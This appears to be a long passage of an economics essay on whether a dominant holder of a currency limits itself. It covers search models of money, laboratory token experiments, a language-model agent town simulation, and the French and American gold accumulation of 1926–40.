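Reducing the disutility of work a hundredfold, from 0.4 to 0.004, raises the limit about sixfold, while increasing the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.999 raises it about fiftyfold. An agent that cares almost as much about next year as about today would therefore keep earning money for a long time, even if it found the work fairly burdensome.

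This is satiation, since the coins a person turns down are just as acceptable to others as before. It also depends on earning being costly. In *A Rudimentary Random-Matching Model with Divisible Money and Prices* (Green and Zhou, 1996), people produce goods at no cost. Each extra unit of money is again worth less than the one before, but it is always worth something, so nobody stops selling.

Berentsen's result also relies on small purchases. He assumes that people leave their savings at home and carry one coin to market, so a rich person can't spend faster than a poor one. This assumption doesn't fit an agent with a very large project. If the agent wants a power station that costs a million coins, it can't buy one until it has the full million. Each additional coin becomes more valuable to it as it approaches that price, and it has a reason to stop only after the purchase, provided it isn't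 already planning another.

People who have reached their limit also stop producing, which hurts everyone else. Berentsen compares an equilibrium in which people stop at one coin with another in which they stop at two. Both have half as many coins as people, U = 1, C = 0.6, δ = 0.95 and q = 1/3. People are better off on average when they stop at two, because more of them are willing to sell. His formulas imply that trades are then about 36 per cent more frequent.

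### One holder who sits on most of the coins

All these models assume so many people that no one person's savings affect anyone else. But a hoarder is fairly easy to add to the town that Rupert and colleagues describe. The following calculation illustrates this and does not come from their paper.

There are half as many coins as people. Everyone can hold at most one coin, except for one person who has somehow collected a share *s* of them and never spends any. The fraction of people with a coin they are willing to spend is then

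μ = 0.5 × (1 − s)

A sale needs a buyer with a coin and a seller without one, so the amount of trade is proportional to μ × (1 − μ). Leaving barter aside and keeping u = 10, c = 4 and r = 0.1, the equations give these results when everyone accepts coins:

| Share hoarded | Trade, μ(1 − μ) | Chance that a suitable seller has no coin | Chance that a suitable buyer has a coin | Lifetime value with a coin | Lifetime value without one |
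|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| 50% | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 17.0 | 9.3 |
| 90% | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 11.2 | 2.4 |

Trade falls by about four-fifths when one person hoards 90 per cent of the coins, but the remaining coins become easier to spend. When nobody hoards, half of the people who make what a coin holder wants already have a coin and won't sell. When 90 per cent of the coins are hoarded, almost all of these producers will sell. The advantage of having a coin over not having one grows from 6.4 to 8.8, and the threshold for accepting coins falls from 13 per cent to 7 per cent. Everyone is poorer, including the people who still have coins, but people without a coin have more reason to accept one.

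Hoarding does not by itself make money unacceptable in this model. The hoarder's first few coins will be very easy to spend, and spending them all returns the town to the top row of the table, where people still accept coins. A government, by contrast, can keep issuing new coins until nobody wants them.

The danger to the hoarder is that someone will introduce a substitute. Suppose a few new coins appear, made by someone else. Townspeople without a coin should accept a new one if the share of suitable meetings in which they could spend it is at least

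r × (V₀ + c) / (u − c)

The share of people who must support the new coin for it to get started is 26 per cent when nobody hoards, 22 per cent when one person hoards half the old coins, and 11 per cent when one person hoards 90 per cent of them. The share falls because people give up less than they used to by holding out for old coins.

Switching usually has a cost, though. People must learn to recognise the new coins, change their prices and persuade one another to move. Let this cost *K* per person, and suppose that the town could issue new coins to half of its people, which would bring trade back to 0.25. The average lifetime gain from the new coins is then

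(s² / 4) × (u − c) / r = 15 × s²

If *K* is 5, which is half the benefit of one purchase, the townspeople gain from switching once one person has hoarded more than 58 per cent of the coins. If *K* is 12, the threshold is 89 per cent. If *K* is above 15, the townspeople are better off keeping the old coins even if none circulate.

A hoarder who foresaw this would either stop in time or try to raise *K*, the cost of switching. In this example, raising *K* from 5 to 16 removes the limit. The others also have to switch together, so they may still not have switched long after it became worthwhile. The hoarder could then go well beyond 58 per cent without losing anything.

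The calculation also assumes that people can rarely barter. In the version where coin holders can't produce, Rupert and colleagues find that the best number of coins is zero if the cobbler wants bread at least half the time, because coins then get in the way of barter. A hoarder who took coins out of circulation would therefore help the town. Green and Zhou call this sort of mechanism incredible, and it disappears if people can produce while holding a coin. It is then best for half the people to have a coin, however easy barter is.

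Some resources, such as shares, also pay their owner directly. In the same model, if each coin pays its holder enough in every period, people accept coins but never spend them. Without barter, this can happen once the payment is at least r × u, or 1 per period in the example. A coin then has value because of its payments, even if nobody accepts it later. But someone has to keep making those payments, so a hoarder of shares depends more on the company and the courts than on people who would accept the shares in trade.

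### What happens if prices can fall

In the example, a coin always buys exactly one good, which makes hoarding look especially harmful. In a real town, prices would probably fall as coins became scarce, so each remaining coin would buy more.

In Rupert and colleagues' model, buyers and sellers bargain over the size of each purchase. When coins are plentiful, removing some makes each remaining coin buy more. But when coins are already very scarce and people are patient, removing more can make each remaining coin buy less, because there is so little trade that a seller who earns a coin gains less from being in the market at all. A hoarder who already had nearly all the coins could therefore reduce their purchasing power by collecting more, even if people had no substitute. Rupert and colleagues show only that this is possible, and their result depends on coins being indivisible.

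Green and Zhou's money is perfectly divisible, and nothing limits how much of it people can hold. They study equilibria in which every good sells at the same price, *p*. If *m* is the share of people with any money, and *M* is now the total quantity of money, then

M / p = m / (1 − m)

Suppose half the people have money, so that M / p is 1, and then one person locks up 90 per cent of the money. If prices also fall by 90 per cent, M / p is still 1 and the others can trade as before. If prices don't fall, M / p drops to 0.1, and only about 9 per cent of people have any money. Both outcomes are consistent with the model, which has a continuum of equilibria at different price levels. People are better off in the equilibria with more purchasing power in circulation.

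How much a hoarder harms everyone else depends largely on how freely prices adjust. If prices adjust completely, someone could own 90 per cent of the money without anyone noticing, and people would have no reason to look for a substitute. The hoarder's purchasing power would still be enormous at current prices, but spending the money quickly would push prices back up.

### A large trader can decide what others accept

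A few models include a trader large enough to affect the outcome. This trader is usually called a government and represented as a group of people who meet others at random, like everyone else, but follow a common policy.

*Government Transaction Policy, the Medium of Exchange, and Welfare* (Aiyagari and Wallace, 1997) studies an example with two goods and one fiat money, in which a government can make its money the only medium of exchange by favouring it in its own trades. This eliminates a bad equilibrium in which people don't use money, but also an equilibrium with money that would have been better. *Government transaction policy, media of exchange, and prices* (Li and Wright, 1998) lets the government choose both what it accepts and at what price. The effects depend on the government's size, the properties of the money, and the quality of substitutes such as barter or foreign currency.

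In the first example, people should accept coins if others do so more than 23 per cent of the time, which suggests how large such a trader has to be. If a group that makes up a quarter of the town always sells its goods for coins, everyone can count on at least 25 per cent acceptance, and the equilibrium in which nobody accepts coins disappears. To destroy the currency by refusing coins, the group would have to include more than 77 per cent of the town, so with these numbers a large trader can protect a currency much more easily than ruin it.

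A dominant holder who sells things people need could use the same method. Suppose the housemate with 95 counters owns the only washing machine and charges one counter per load. The others then have a reason to keep accepting counters from one another, even if they resent the owner. They will still run out of counters unless the owner spends or lends some.

These models fix the government's policy in advance, so they can't explain why a large trader would choose to protect a currency. *The Transition From Barter to Fiat Money* (Ritter, 1994) addresses this by letting people create money themselves. It shows that if they do so individually, nobody will accept the money. Each person gains by printing another note whenever they want something, so notes would multiply until almost everyone had one and hardly anyone was selling. People foresee this and refuse the notes from the beginning.

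A large group acting as one may restrain itself, because its own members also suffer when trade breaks down. Let *a* be the group's share of the population, *J* the number of different goods, and ρ the group's rate of time preference, which is higher if it is less patient. Ritter finds that people will accept the group's money only if

ρ < a × (J − 2) / J²

With ten goods, the right-hand side is 0.08 × *a*, so a group with a time preference of 2 per cent per period has to include more than a quarter of the population. Ritter's formulas also imply that a group that included everyone would stop issuing money when about 56 per cent of people had a note, and a group with half the population would stop at 67 per cent. A group with a quarter of the population would want to go to 89 per cent, where it would lose nothing by wrecking the currency and going back to barter.

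This is a clear case of a powerful agent limiting itself out of self-interest. Ritter's model is about creating money, but the reasoning extends to other ways of exploiting a currency. A patient agent that does a large share of the town's trading has a reason to look after the currency. In Berentsen's model, though, patience leads people to accumulate more. A patient dominant holder might therefore want a very large hoard and also take care that people keep accepting the currency.

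The group's restraint comes from its need to trade, not from its wealth. Ritter's group members want goods that other people make, and they would have to barter for them if the money failed. An agent that got almost everything from its own machines would be more like a group with a very small *a*, however much money it held. It would lose little by breaking the currency, but it would also have little use for the money.

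A large trader can also drive people away from money gradually. *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money* (Bonetto and Iacopetta, 2018) models government agents who seize money from people at random and spend it on goods. People can also store their wealth as goods. When seizures become more frequent, some people start to prefer goods to money, while others still accept money because their own goods are hard to store. People fleeing real currencies have often behaved similarly.

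### Models with rich and poor

The standard search model of money can't describe a dominant holder. In *A Unified Framework for Monetary Theory and Policy Analysis* (Lagos and Wright, 2003), people trade in random pairs during the day and in an ordinary market at night. At night they can work as much as they like, and each extra hour of work is exactly as unpleasant as the one before. People who did badly during the day work longer to rebuild their savings and those who did well work less, so everyone ends the night with the same amount of money.

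Lagos and Wright chose these preferences because unequal holdings make the mathematics very hard. With this simplification, they estimate that cutting inflation from 10 per cent to zero could be worth 3 to 5 per cent of consumption. But the simplification also means that no one remains a dominant holder after the night market, because everyone leaves with the same amount of money. Anyone who arrived with most of the town's money would have to work a negative number of hours to do so, and Lagos and Wright rule such cases out. No one becomes satiated either, because an extra unit of money is always worth the same at the night market.

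*The Distribution of Money and Prices in Search Equilibrium* (Molico, 2006) lets people hold any amount of money and solves the model on a computer. If new money goes to people in proportion to what they already have, nothing real changes. If everyone gets the same amount of new money, moderate money creation tends to make wealth and prices more equal and people better off, while rapid money creation does the reverse.

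Kam, Kao and Lee (2025), in *Inflation, inequality, and welfare in a competitive search model*, find a similar reversal when people can choose which sellers to approach. Buyers can look for better terms or a better chance of being served. Higher inflation reduces everyone's chance of making a purchase, but it reduces poorer people's chances more, so inequality in money holdings first falls as inflation rises and then increases. If this is right, the people with the most money may be among the last to have trouble using a weakening currency, and so have less reason to protect it.

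*An analytical model of search and bargaining with divisible money* (Kamiya and Kubota, 2025) describes an economy in which starting production has a fixed cost. People work when they have no money and stop once they have enough. When they buy something, they spend all their money and go back to work. As in the hoarding example, the number of trades is proportional to the share of people who have money multiplied by the share who don't, so it depends on who holds the money as well as how much there is. A government can increase output by redistributing a fixed quantity of money.

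Kamiya and Kubota's model also links the value of money to the share of people who have none. With their benchmark numbers, the economy is in a steady state when about 46 per cent of people have no money. If the share is higher, people with money can find sellers easily, which makes money more useful now than it will be later. The value of an extra unit of money then has to keep falling for everyone's choices to remain consistent. Their formula implies a fall of about 3 per cent per period if 60 per cent of people have no money.

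This is close to a case of concentration destroying a currency, although neither resentment nor a switch to a substitute is involved. The result is also fragile, because Kamiya and Kubota describe only what happens near the steady state and note that the economy might recover if people stopped spending all their money at once. They also cap how much money anyone can hold, partly to ignore "very rich agents who exist only off-path", meaning people whom the equilibrium never produces.

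## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Search models don't determine which equilibrium a group will settle into, and most leave out resentment of the rich. Laboratory experiments can help us study both. Experimenters give volunteers goods or worthless tokens to trade, and pay them cash for the points they earn.

### What makes people accept a token

*Learning to Speculate* (Duffy, 2000) describes a laboratory version of Kiyotaki and Wright's model with groups of 18 or 24 people. A third of each group want good 1 but make good 2, a third want good 2 but make good 3, and a third want good 3 but make good 1. No two producers can satisfy each other with a single swap, so somebody has to accept a good they don't want and trade it later. Good 1 costs the least to store and good 3 costs the most.

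People who want good 1 can keep good 2 or swap it for good 3, which costs more to store but is what the makers of good 1 want. The swap earns them more if the extra storage cost is small enough. Ochs and Duffy (1999), in *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, found that people strongly tended to avoid the swap even when it would have earned them more. Ochs and Duffy concluded that people chose mainly by what had worked for them in the past. In a later experiment with a worthless token, Duffy and Ochs (2002), in *Intrinsically Worthless Objects as Media of Exchange*, found that people nearly always offered to trade for the token when doing so lowered their storage costs.

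People who go by past payoffs will probably keep accepting a dominant holder's currency until it stops working well for them. They may also be slow to adopt a substitute that benefits them only once others use it. Copying others can speed up adoption. Duffy describes simulations in which simple learning programs failed to discover the profitable swap in 1,000 rounds. In other simulations, agents discovered it in up to 89 per cent of runs after the programmer both reduced the extra storage cost and let some agents imitate strategies that were doing well across the population.

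Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and Trust among Strangers*, studied a simpler problem with 448 students. In each round, half the players could help a partner. Helping cost the helper 6 points and gave the partner 12. Partners changed at random and stayed anonymous, so nobody could return a favour directly except in groups of two. Some groups also had tokens, which players could offer in exchange for help but never redeem. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*, give the rates of helping:

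| Group size | No tokens | Tokens, when the person needing help had one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 47.9% |
| 32 | 28.5% | 51.7% |

Tokens made pairs less helpful but large groups much more helpful. Bigoni and colleagues explain that a norm of free help works only if almost everyone follows it and punishes breaches in the same way. With tokens, someone who refuses to help doesn't receive a token, and a few people can trade even if the rest of the group ignores the tokens. Three or four of the housemates could therefore start a substitute currency before the others join.

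Tokens also made people less willing to help anyone who had none. In the groups without tokens, 45.6 per cent of potential helpers helped for nothing. In the groups with tokens, 13.9 per cent did so when their partner had no token to give. Some of the extra refusals may be deserved, since a person without a token may have refused to help earlier. But if helpers also refuse people whose tokens have ended up with a hoarder, those people will be worse off than if the group had never used tokens, and they will have a strong reason to work for the hoarder.

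Players in this experiment could hold any number of tokens, yet Bigoni and colleagues report no overaccumulation. Camera and Casari (2014), in *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange*, ran a similar game in groups of four with a limit of two tokens each. Tokens changed hands in 67.5 per cent of the encounters where the buyer had one, compared with 51.5 per cent in the groups of four without a limit. Buyers had no token in 32.6 per cent of encounters with the limit and 39.5 per cent without it. A limit may help tokens circulate, but the two experiments also differed in what players learned about the rest of the group.

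### What makes people stop

The clearest failure came from giving people too many tokens. The game usually has four tokens for eight players, but Bigoni and colleagues gave 48 students five tokens each, or 40 per group. Players needed help every other round and could pay only one token for it, so five tokens would last ten rounds. Because the game ended at random, they could expect only about three more rounds, so they had little reason to earn another token. By the fifth and last game, players traded help for tokens in 13.7 per cent of the encounters where they could, compared with 74.0 per cent with the usual supply.

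| Tokens in a group of eight | Rate of helping in the last game |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| 4 | 71.9% |
| 40 | 14.6% |

This is satiation among the sellers. It suggests a danger for a hoarder who spends too fast, because the spending could leave everyone with enough tokens. If prices could change, the tokens might just buy less, but this game fixed the price of help at one token. The players also did worse with a failed currency than with none, so a group that abandons its money may not return to helping for free.

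People also stop accepting tokens when they know the game is about to end. *Is Money Essential?* (Jiang, Norman and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem to three players and two meetings. Player 1 can offer a token to player 2 for a good, and player 2 can then offer it to player 3. If player 3 knows the game is about to end, the token is worthless to them, so player 2 should refuse it too. In another version, sellers can't tell which meeting they are in. They have an even chance of getting to spend the token, so accepting it is worthwhile if the good is worth more than twice what it costs to make.

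Money raised payoffs significantly in the version with uncertainty. When everyone knew the timing, some people accepted tokens at first, but the benefit faded quickly as they learned that accepting them lowered their payoffs.

The same logic could apply to a dominant holder of a currency. If everybody knew that the currency would collapse when one agent held 90 per cent of it, no seller would want to be the last to accept it before then, or the second last, so it might fail much earlier. If nobody knew the limit, people could keep accepting the currency long after they had begun to worry. An agent that wanted to keep accumulating would therefore have a reason to hide how much it held.

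### Gifts, prices and rich buyers

In *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange*, Duffy and Puzzello (2013) let people bargain over prices. Their basic sessions with money involved 80 people, in four groups of six and four of 14. Everyone began with eight worthless tokens. In each period, every buyer asked a randomly chosen seller for some quantity of a good and offered any number of tokens, including none. The seller accepted or refused. Everyone then entered a common market, where they could replenish or spend their tokens. After each period, the game had a 5/6 chance of continuing, and the tokens vanished when it ended.

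The best possible system of gifts would have earned players about 5 per cent more than the predicted outcome with money. Players still chose money, and more than 95 per cent of accepted proposals included tokens. Neither system worked as well as it could have. Sellers accepted only 51 per cent of offers in groups of six and 41 per cent in groups of 14, mostly because buyers asked for too much and offered too little. Players earned 43 per cent of the maximum in the smaller groups and 31 per cent in the larger ones. Groups without any tokens exchanged only small quantities and did significantly worse.

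Sellers in this experiment could see how many tokens the buyer had, which makes it one of the few tests of how people treat a rich customer. At the same price per unit, sellers were less likely to accept an offer from a buyer who had more tokens. They may have resented rich buyers, or thought that a rich buyer could afford a better offer. In completed trades, buyers with more tokens paid higher prices.

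The evidence for this is fairly weak. When Duffy and Puzzello instead accounted for the quantity and the number of tokens separately, the buyer's wealth made no significant difference. In both analyses, rich sellers were less willing to sell, as Berentsen's model of satiation would predict. No player came close to being a dominant holder, and everyone started each new game with eight tokens.

In a second experiment, reported in Duffy and Puzzello's *Experimental Evidence on the Essentiality and Neutrality of Money*, tokens made people better off if they were available from the start. They did not help when introduced by surprise to groups that had already traded for some time without them. Handing out a substitute currency, such as matchsticks, may therefore not be enough to get people to use it. However, these groups had never used money, and a group that already uses one currency might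 find it easier to learn another.

### Paying to make someone poorer

In all these games, people refused tokens mainly to protect their own earnings. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) tested whether people would give up their own money just to destroy someone else's. Reason's *Burn the Rich* (2002) reports that the participants played in groups of four. Most players paid to "burn" other people's money, and they burned more from those who were richer or ranked higher.

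Raising the price of burning did not discourage people much. The price elasticity was mostly below one, so a 10 per cent rise in price reduced burning by less than 10 per cent, and people spent more on burning in total.

One explanation is that players wanted to punish selfishness, since the rich in many games got rich by not cooperating. In *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007), Dawes, Fowler and colleagues designed a game in which changing other players' incomes could not encourage cooperation. People still paid to reduce some incomes and raise others, and inequality strongly affected how often and by how much. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) assigned incomes at random in groups of four, so nobody could have earned a high income by mistreating the others. Players who more strongly preferred equality were also more willing to punish free-riders in a separate game.

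People may not always unite against the richest. *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) reports three experiments in which people won money by betting and sometimes received extra money arbitrarily. About 80 per cent of those who burned or redistributed money did so in ways that favoured equal ranks. But people the experimenter had disadvantaged targeted the arbitrary gifts, while those with the advantage were at least as aggressive towards money that others had earned. The poor might therefore be less hostile to a dominant holder if they thought it had earned its fortune, and some of the fairly rich might side with it.

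People who are willing to pay to destroy others' money could abandon a currency sooner. In the hoarding example from the search models, switching at a cost of 5 became worthwhile once one person had hoarded 58 per cent of the coins. If each of the townspeople would also pay 1.25, an eighth of the benefit of one purchase, to see the hoard become worthless, they would gain from switching at 50 per cent. With a switching cost of 12, the threshold falls only from 89 to 85 per cent.

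This may exaggerate the effect, because one person can burn a rich player's money without anyone else's help, while abandoning a currency requires others to do the same. Burning is also closer to expropriation than to abandonment, because it destroys the rich player's money and leaves everyone else's as good as before. People who could burn a hoard might therefore prefer that to giving up the currency.

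### Markets of AI agents

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a neighbourhood of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could set. Software tracked every rupee through 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

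The agents hoarded money without anyone telling them to. In one set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees. Almost 13 simulated days later, they still had 96.7 per cent of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the agents who got nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Regmi and colleagues compare this with human households, which typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

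Wealth was concentrated from the beginning. The richest tenth of agents held more than half of it throughout, though their share was somewhat lower in the longer runs. The Gini coefficient in this table would be 0 if all agents had the same amount and close to 1 if one agent had everything.

| Length of run | Number of runs | Share held by richest tenth | Gini coefficient | Correlation between first and last wealth ranks |
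|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 57.7% | 0.672 | 0.964 |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 54.1% | 0.654 | 0.832 |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 51.2% | 0.643 | 0.752 |

So the simulation gives no sign that one agent would have ended up owning everything. It does suggest how money can build up in businesses instead of reaching workers. When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but total wages rose by a statistically insignificant 3 per cent. In the search models, hoarding does the most damage when prices fail to adjust, and owners in the simulation changed only about 0.3 per cent of the prices on their menus.

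The other agents kept working and buying, and neither withdrew nor punished the rich. But they had very few alternatives, because the simulation had no government and its 19 available actions did not include issuing a new currency or confiscating money. They could barely discuss the matter either. Invitations to talk failed at least 94 per cent of the time, usually because the platform limited simultaneous conversations. People in the same position might also have kept working and buying.

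The choice of model also affected the results. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced it with the even smaller gpt-oss-20b, the Gini coefficient rose by 5.8 per cent and the median agent's wealth fell by 22.9 per cent. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, though only six pairs of runs tested this. Much stronger models might spend, hoard or organise differently.

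Other simulations give mixed evidence on how closely AI traders resemble people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both announce prices, markets of AI agents came less close to the competitive price than markets of people did. By contrast, *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2025) describes AI players in an online game who specialised in different roles and traded at prices that followed supply and demand. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns that simulated people often fail to keep a stable personality and that their societies tend to be brittle over long periods. These problems are a good reason not to use such agents to predict when people would abandon a currency, but they matter less for studying what AI agents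 themselves would do.

### A test with a hoard and a substitute

None of these experiments gave one participant nearly all the tokens while letting the others leave for a substitute. *Money and the Scale of Cooperation* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2015) came closest to including an outside option. People in that study chose between a low-value partnership and a high-value group of strangers, and having money led them to interact on a larger scale. But nobody in the large group started with a dominant share of the tokens.

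A direct test could adapt Duffy and Puzzello's game for groups of 14. Thirteen players would each start with one blue token, and all players could pay in hundredths of a token. The fourteenth player would start with one blue token in half the groups and 247, or 95 per cent of the total, in the other half. The thirteen would have the same amount of money in both cases, so any difference in their behaviour would come from the hoard. Half the groups of each kind would also get red tokens, shared equally among all 14 players, which they could use instead of blue ones. With eight groups in each of the four conditions, the experiment would need 448 people, as many as Camera and colleagues recruited.

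If sellers switched to red tokens more often when one player had a hoard, concentration would be driving them away. That alone would not make accumulation self-limiting, because the rich player might still earn more than anyone else. The experimenter would have to repeat the game with hoards of 13, 39 and 117 tokens (50, 75 and 90 per cent of the total) and check whether the rich player's earnings peaked at a share below 95 per cent. Charging people a few points to switch to red tokens would show how much the peak depends on the cost of switching.

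In the last step, the rich players would choose the size of their own hoards after seeing what happened in earlier groups. Some might stop at the most profitable size, while others might take everything and offer the sellers a few blue tokens each to refuse red ones. The same game would work with AI agents if they could talk to one another and propose a new currency.

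## Gold piled up in France and the United States

Between 1926 and 1940, France and the United States accumulated most of the world's monetary gold. France's share rose from 7 to 27 per cent in six years, and the American share later reached 70 per cent. Governments settled debts with one another in gold, but within countries most people already used notes and bank deposits, which could circulate without gold.

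### How gold backed other money

Under the gold standard, a central bank promised to exchange its notes for a fixed weight of gold. In the United States, an ounce cost $20.67. To keep this promise, the bank held gold worth a fraction of the notes and deposits it had issued, called its cover ratio. In the late 1920s the law required a ratio of at least 35 per cent in France and, for notes, 40 per cent in the United States, but set no maximum in either country. Central banks usually kept a margin above the minimum of 7 to 10 per cent of their liabilities, according to *The Gold-Exchange Standard and the Great Depression* (Eichengreen, 1987).

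Suppose a central bank with a cover ratio of 40 per cent loses $40 million of gold to another country. Its notes and deposits have to shrink by $100 million to restore the ratio. The bank that receives the gold could issue an extra $100 million, but it doesn't have to. If it issues less, the world has the same amount of gold but less money.

The government had fixed the dollar price of gold, so a scramble for gold could not raise that price and instead lowered the price of everything else. The economist James Hamilton gives an example in a comment on Irwin's *The French Gold Sink and the Great Deflation of 1929–32* (2012). If an ounce of gold costs $20 and a potato costs 10 cents, an ounce buys 200 potatoes. If people come to value an ounce at 250 potatoes while it still costs $20, the price of a potato has to fall to 8 cents.

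### How France got its gold

French prices doubled between 1923 and 1926. In December 1926 the government stabilised the franc at a low exchange rate, and money began to flow back into the country. The Bank of France at first bought mostly pounds and dollars with its new francs. Then the Monetary Law of June 1928 barred it from buying more foreign currency and from buying bonds to put money into circulation. French banks were reluctant to borrow from the Bank of France, so they often got the extra francs their customers wanted by bringing it gold from abroad.

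The Bank of France's gold more than doubled between 1928 and 1931, but the French money supply grew by only about 2 per cent. By 1932 the cover ratio was close to 80 per cent. World gold reserves grew by 24 per cent between December 1927 and December 1932, and Irwin finds that France absorbed almost all the increase. Keynes joked that once the last gold bar was safely in the bank, a German chemist should announce a way to make gold for sixpence an ounce.

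The Bank of France maintained that it had only accepted the gold that people brought to its counter. In January 1931 it considered suspending its purchases if the cover ratio reached 55 per cent. The ratio soon reached that level, but the bank rejected the idea because stopping would have required a new law and might have pushed up the franc. When British officials asked for help that winter, the French told them to raise British interest rates if they wanted to attract gold. Ralph Hawtrey of the British Treasury pointed out that Britain was complaining about the loss of gold because it forced Britain to raise rates.

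### How much of the deflation came from hoarding

Irwin estimates how much gold France and the United States held beyond what they needed. He takes each country's cover ratio in June 1928, *r*, and asks how much gold it would have required later to keep the same ratio:

excess gold = gold held − *r* × notes and deposits

For example, a bank starts with 40 tonnes of gold and liabilities worth 100 tonnes, so *r* is 0.4. If it later has 60 tonnes and liabilities worth 110, it needs only 44 tonnes to keep the same ratio, and the other 16 are excess.

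The two countries' excess grew from 5 per cent of the world's gold in May 1929 to 12.6 per cent in August 1931. Throughout, the United States held about 60 per cent of the excess and France about 40 per cent. The United States had more gold to begin with, and its central bank, the Federal Reserve, had attracted more by raising interest rates in 1928.

To find out what this did to prices, Irwin uses the relationship between gold and world wholesale prices from 1840 to 1914:

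change in prices = −3% + 0.92 × growth in gold

The gold stock therefore had to grow by a little over 3 per cent a year to keep prices steady. It grew at about that rate after 1928, but the "effective" stock, which leaves out the excess, did not.

| Year | Growth in gold | Growth in effective gold | Predicted change in prices | Actual change in prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 2.4% | −4.8% | −7.4% | −5.1% |
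| 1930 | 3.4% | −1.7% | −4.5% | −15.7% |
| 1931 | 2.7% | 0.5% | −2.5% | −14.4% |

The falls predicted from the effective stock add up to about 14 percentage points, or 40 per cent of the actual deflation. Irwin thinks the two countries were also indirectly responsible for some of the rest, because falling prices made debts harder to repay, which helped cause bank failures.

The 40 per cent figure is uncertain. The formula predicts the biggest fall in 1929, the year when prices fell least. It also accounts for only about a tenth of the yearly variation in prices before 1914, and Irwin has to assume that the relationship still held after the First World War.

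Other economists divide the blame differently. Scott Sumner attributes about half of the increase in demand for gold from 1926 to 1932 to France and less than a quarter to the United States. His estimate includes private demand as well as central banks' demand. Ben Bernanke and Ilian Mihov partly defend the Bank of France because its ratio of money to reserves hardly changed if one counts its pounds and dollars as reserves. Irwin replies that France had explicitly refused to count them. Sandeep Mazumder and John Wood argue that prices had to fall once countries returned to gold at pre-war exchange rates after wartime inflation. Irwin objects that this does not explain why prices fell so suddenly in 1929.

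In Uneasy Money's *Milton Friedman and How not to Think about the Gold Standard*, the economist David Glasner puts the main blame on France, arguing that the Bank of France's enormous demand for gold raised gold's value everywhere. He disagrees with the many economists who say that France should have let its gold raise French prices. He argues that no country on the gold standard could choose its own price level, because traders kept the price of wheat in Paris close to the price in London.

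Eichengreen finds that central banks contributed to the gold shortage by rushing to sell pounds and dollars after 1930, but that French and American policy mattered more.

Hamilton imagines a world of two identical countries that both raise interest rates to attract gold. Neither gets any, but prices fall in both. The size of a hoard is therefore an imperfect measure of the harm, and agents competing for a scarce currency could do a lot of damage before any of them became a dominant holder.

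### The others leave and the hoard gains

In 1928 the Swedish economist Gustav Cassel predicted that if a general competition for gold drove prices down and made debts unpayable, the countries losing gold would respond with a powerful weapon, "simply the abolition of gold as a monetary standard". Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, the United States in 1933 and France in 1936. Countries on the gold standard began to recover only after they left it.

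Leaving gold was much easier than switching from counters to matchsticks. Each government could do it alone, and the British kept using the same pound notes, which their government simply no longer promised to exchange for gold. In the hoarding example from the search models, the others tolerated a dominant holder for longer when switching was harder. Here switching was fairly easy, yet Britain stayed on gold through more than two years of rapidly falling prices.

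This abandonment of the gold standard did not make France's gold worthless. France had more gold than before, and each ounce bought about 50 per cent more because world wholesale prices fell by 34 per cent between 1929 and 1931.

The losers included central banks that had held pounds instead of gold. The National Bank of Belgium lost a quarter of the domestic value of its £12 million when Britain devalued, and it quickly sold its dollars. In 23 European countries, not counting France, foreign currency fell from 35 per cent of reserves at the end of 1930 to 19 per cent a year later. These central banks were giving up other governments' promises and trying to get gold, which France had been collecting.

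France did lose some power over others. Milton Friedman remarked that in the late 1920s the governor of the Bank of France could have forced Britain off gold at any time by withdrawing his deposits from London. That threat ended once Britain left gold. Irwin notes that by 1932 France could take as much gold as it liked without much effect on world prices, because so many countries had stopped tying their money to gold. A hoard can evidently keep its purchasing power after it stops giving its owner power over other people.

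### The United States becomes the main buyer

The United States had already piled up gold after the First World War. In 1923 Keynes pointed out that it was burying the gold in vaults to stop it from raising prices, so gold's value now depended largely on American policy. Anyone who trusted gold, he wrote, was relying on the United States to be "foolish enough" to keep taking unwanted gold, yet sensible enough to hold its value steady. He thought the country might one day refuse to take any more.

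In January 1934, after ordering Americans to hand in most of their gold, the US government raised the price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce and kept buying. The United States then held about 30 per cent of world reserves. Time put the share at 57 per cent in 1939. *The Gold Problem Today* (1940), by E. A. Goldenweiser, the Federal Reserve's director of research, put it at about 60 per cent by January 1940, worth $17.6 billion. By September 1940 it was 70 per cent, according to the Auckland Star's *United States' Gold Stocks* (1940).

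The United States took in $10.7 billion of foreign gold and silver in the six years to 1940. Goldenweiser attributes only $2.2 billion of this to the country's surplus in trade and services. At least $5.5 billion was capital that people had moved out of Europe in fear or used to buy back their debts. The United States became a dominant holder partly because other people wanted to keep their wealth there.

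The high price also led mines to produce more gold. World production in 1936 was a record 35 million ounces, Time's *Gold Grief* reported the following spring, and forecasters soon expected twice the output of 1929. Industry and jewellers used only about 5 per cent of the gold produced. At that rate, the $11.7 billion of gold the United States then owned would have lasted them about 190 years. A rumour that the United States would cut its price to $25 an ounce caused a panic on the Johannesburg stock exchange.

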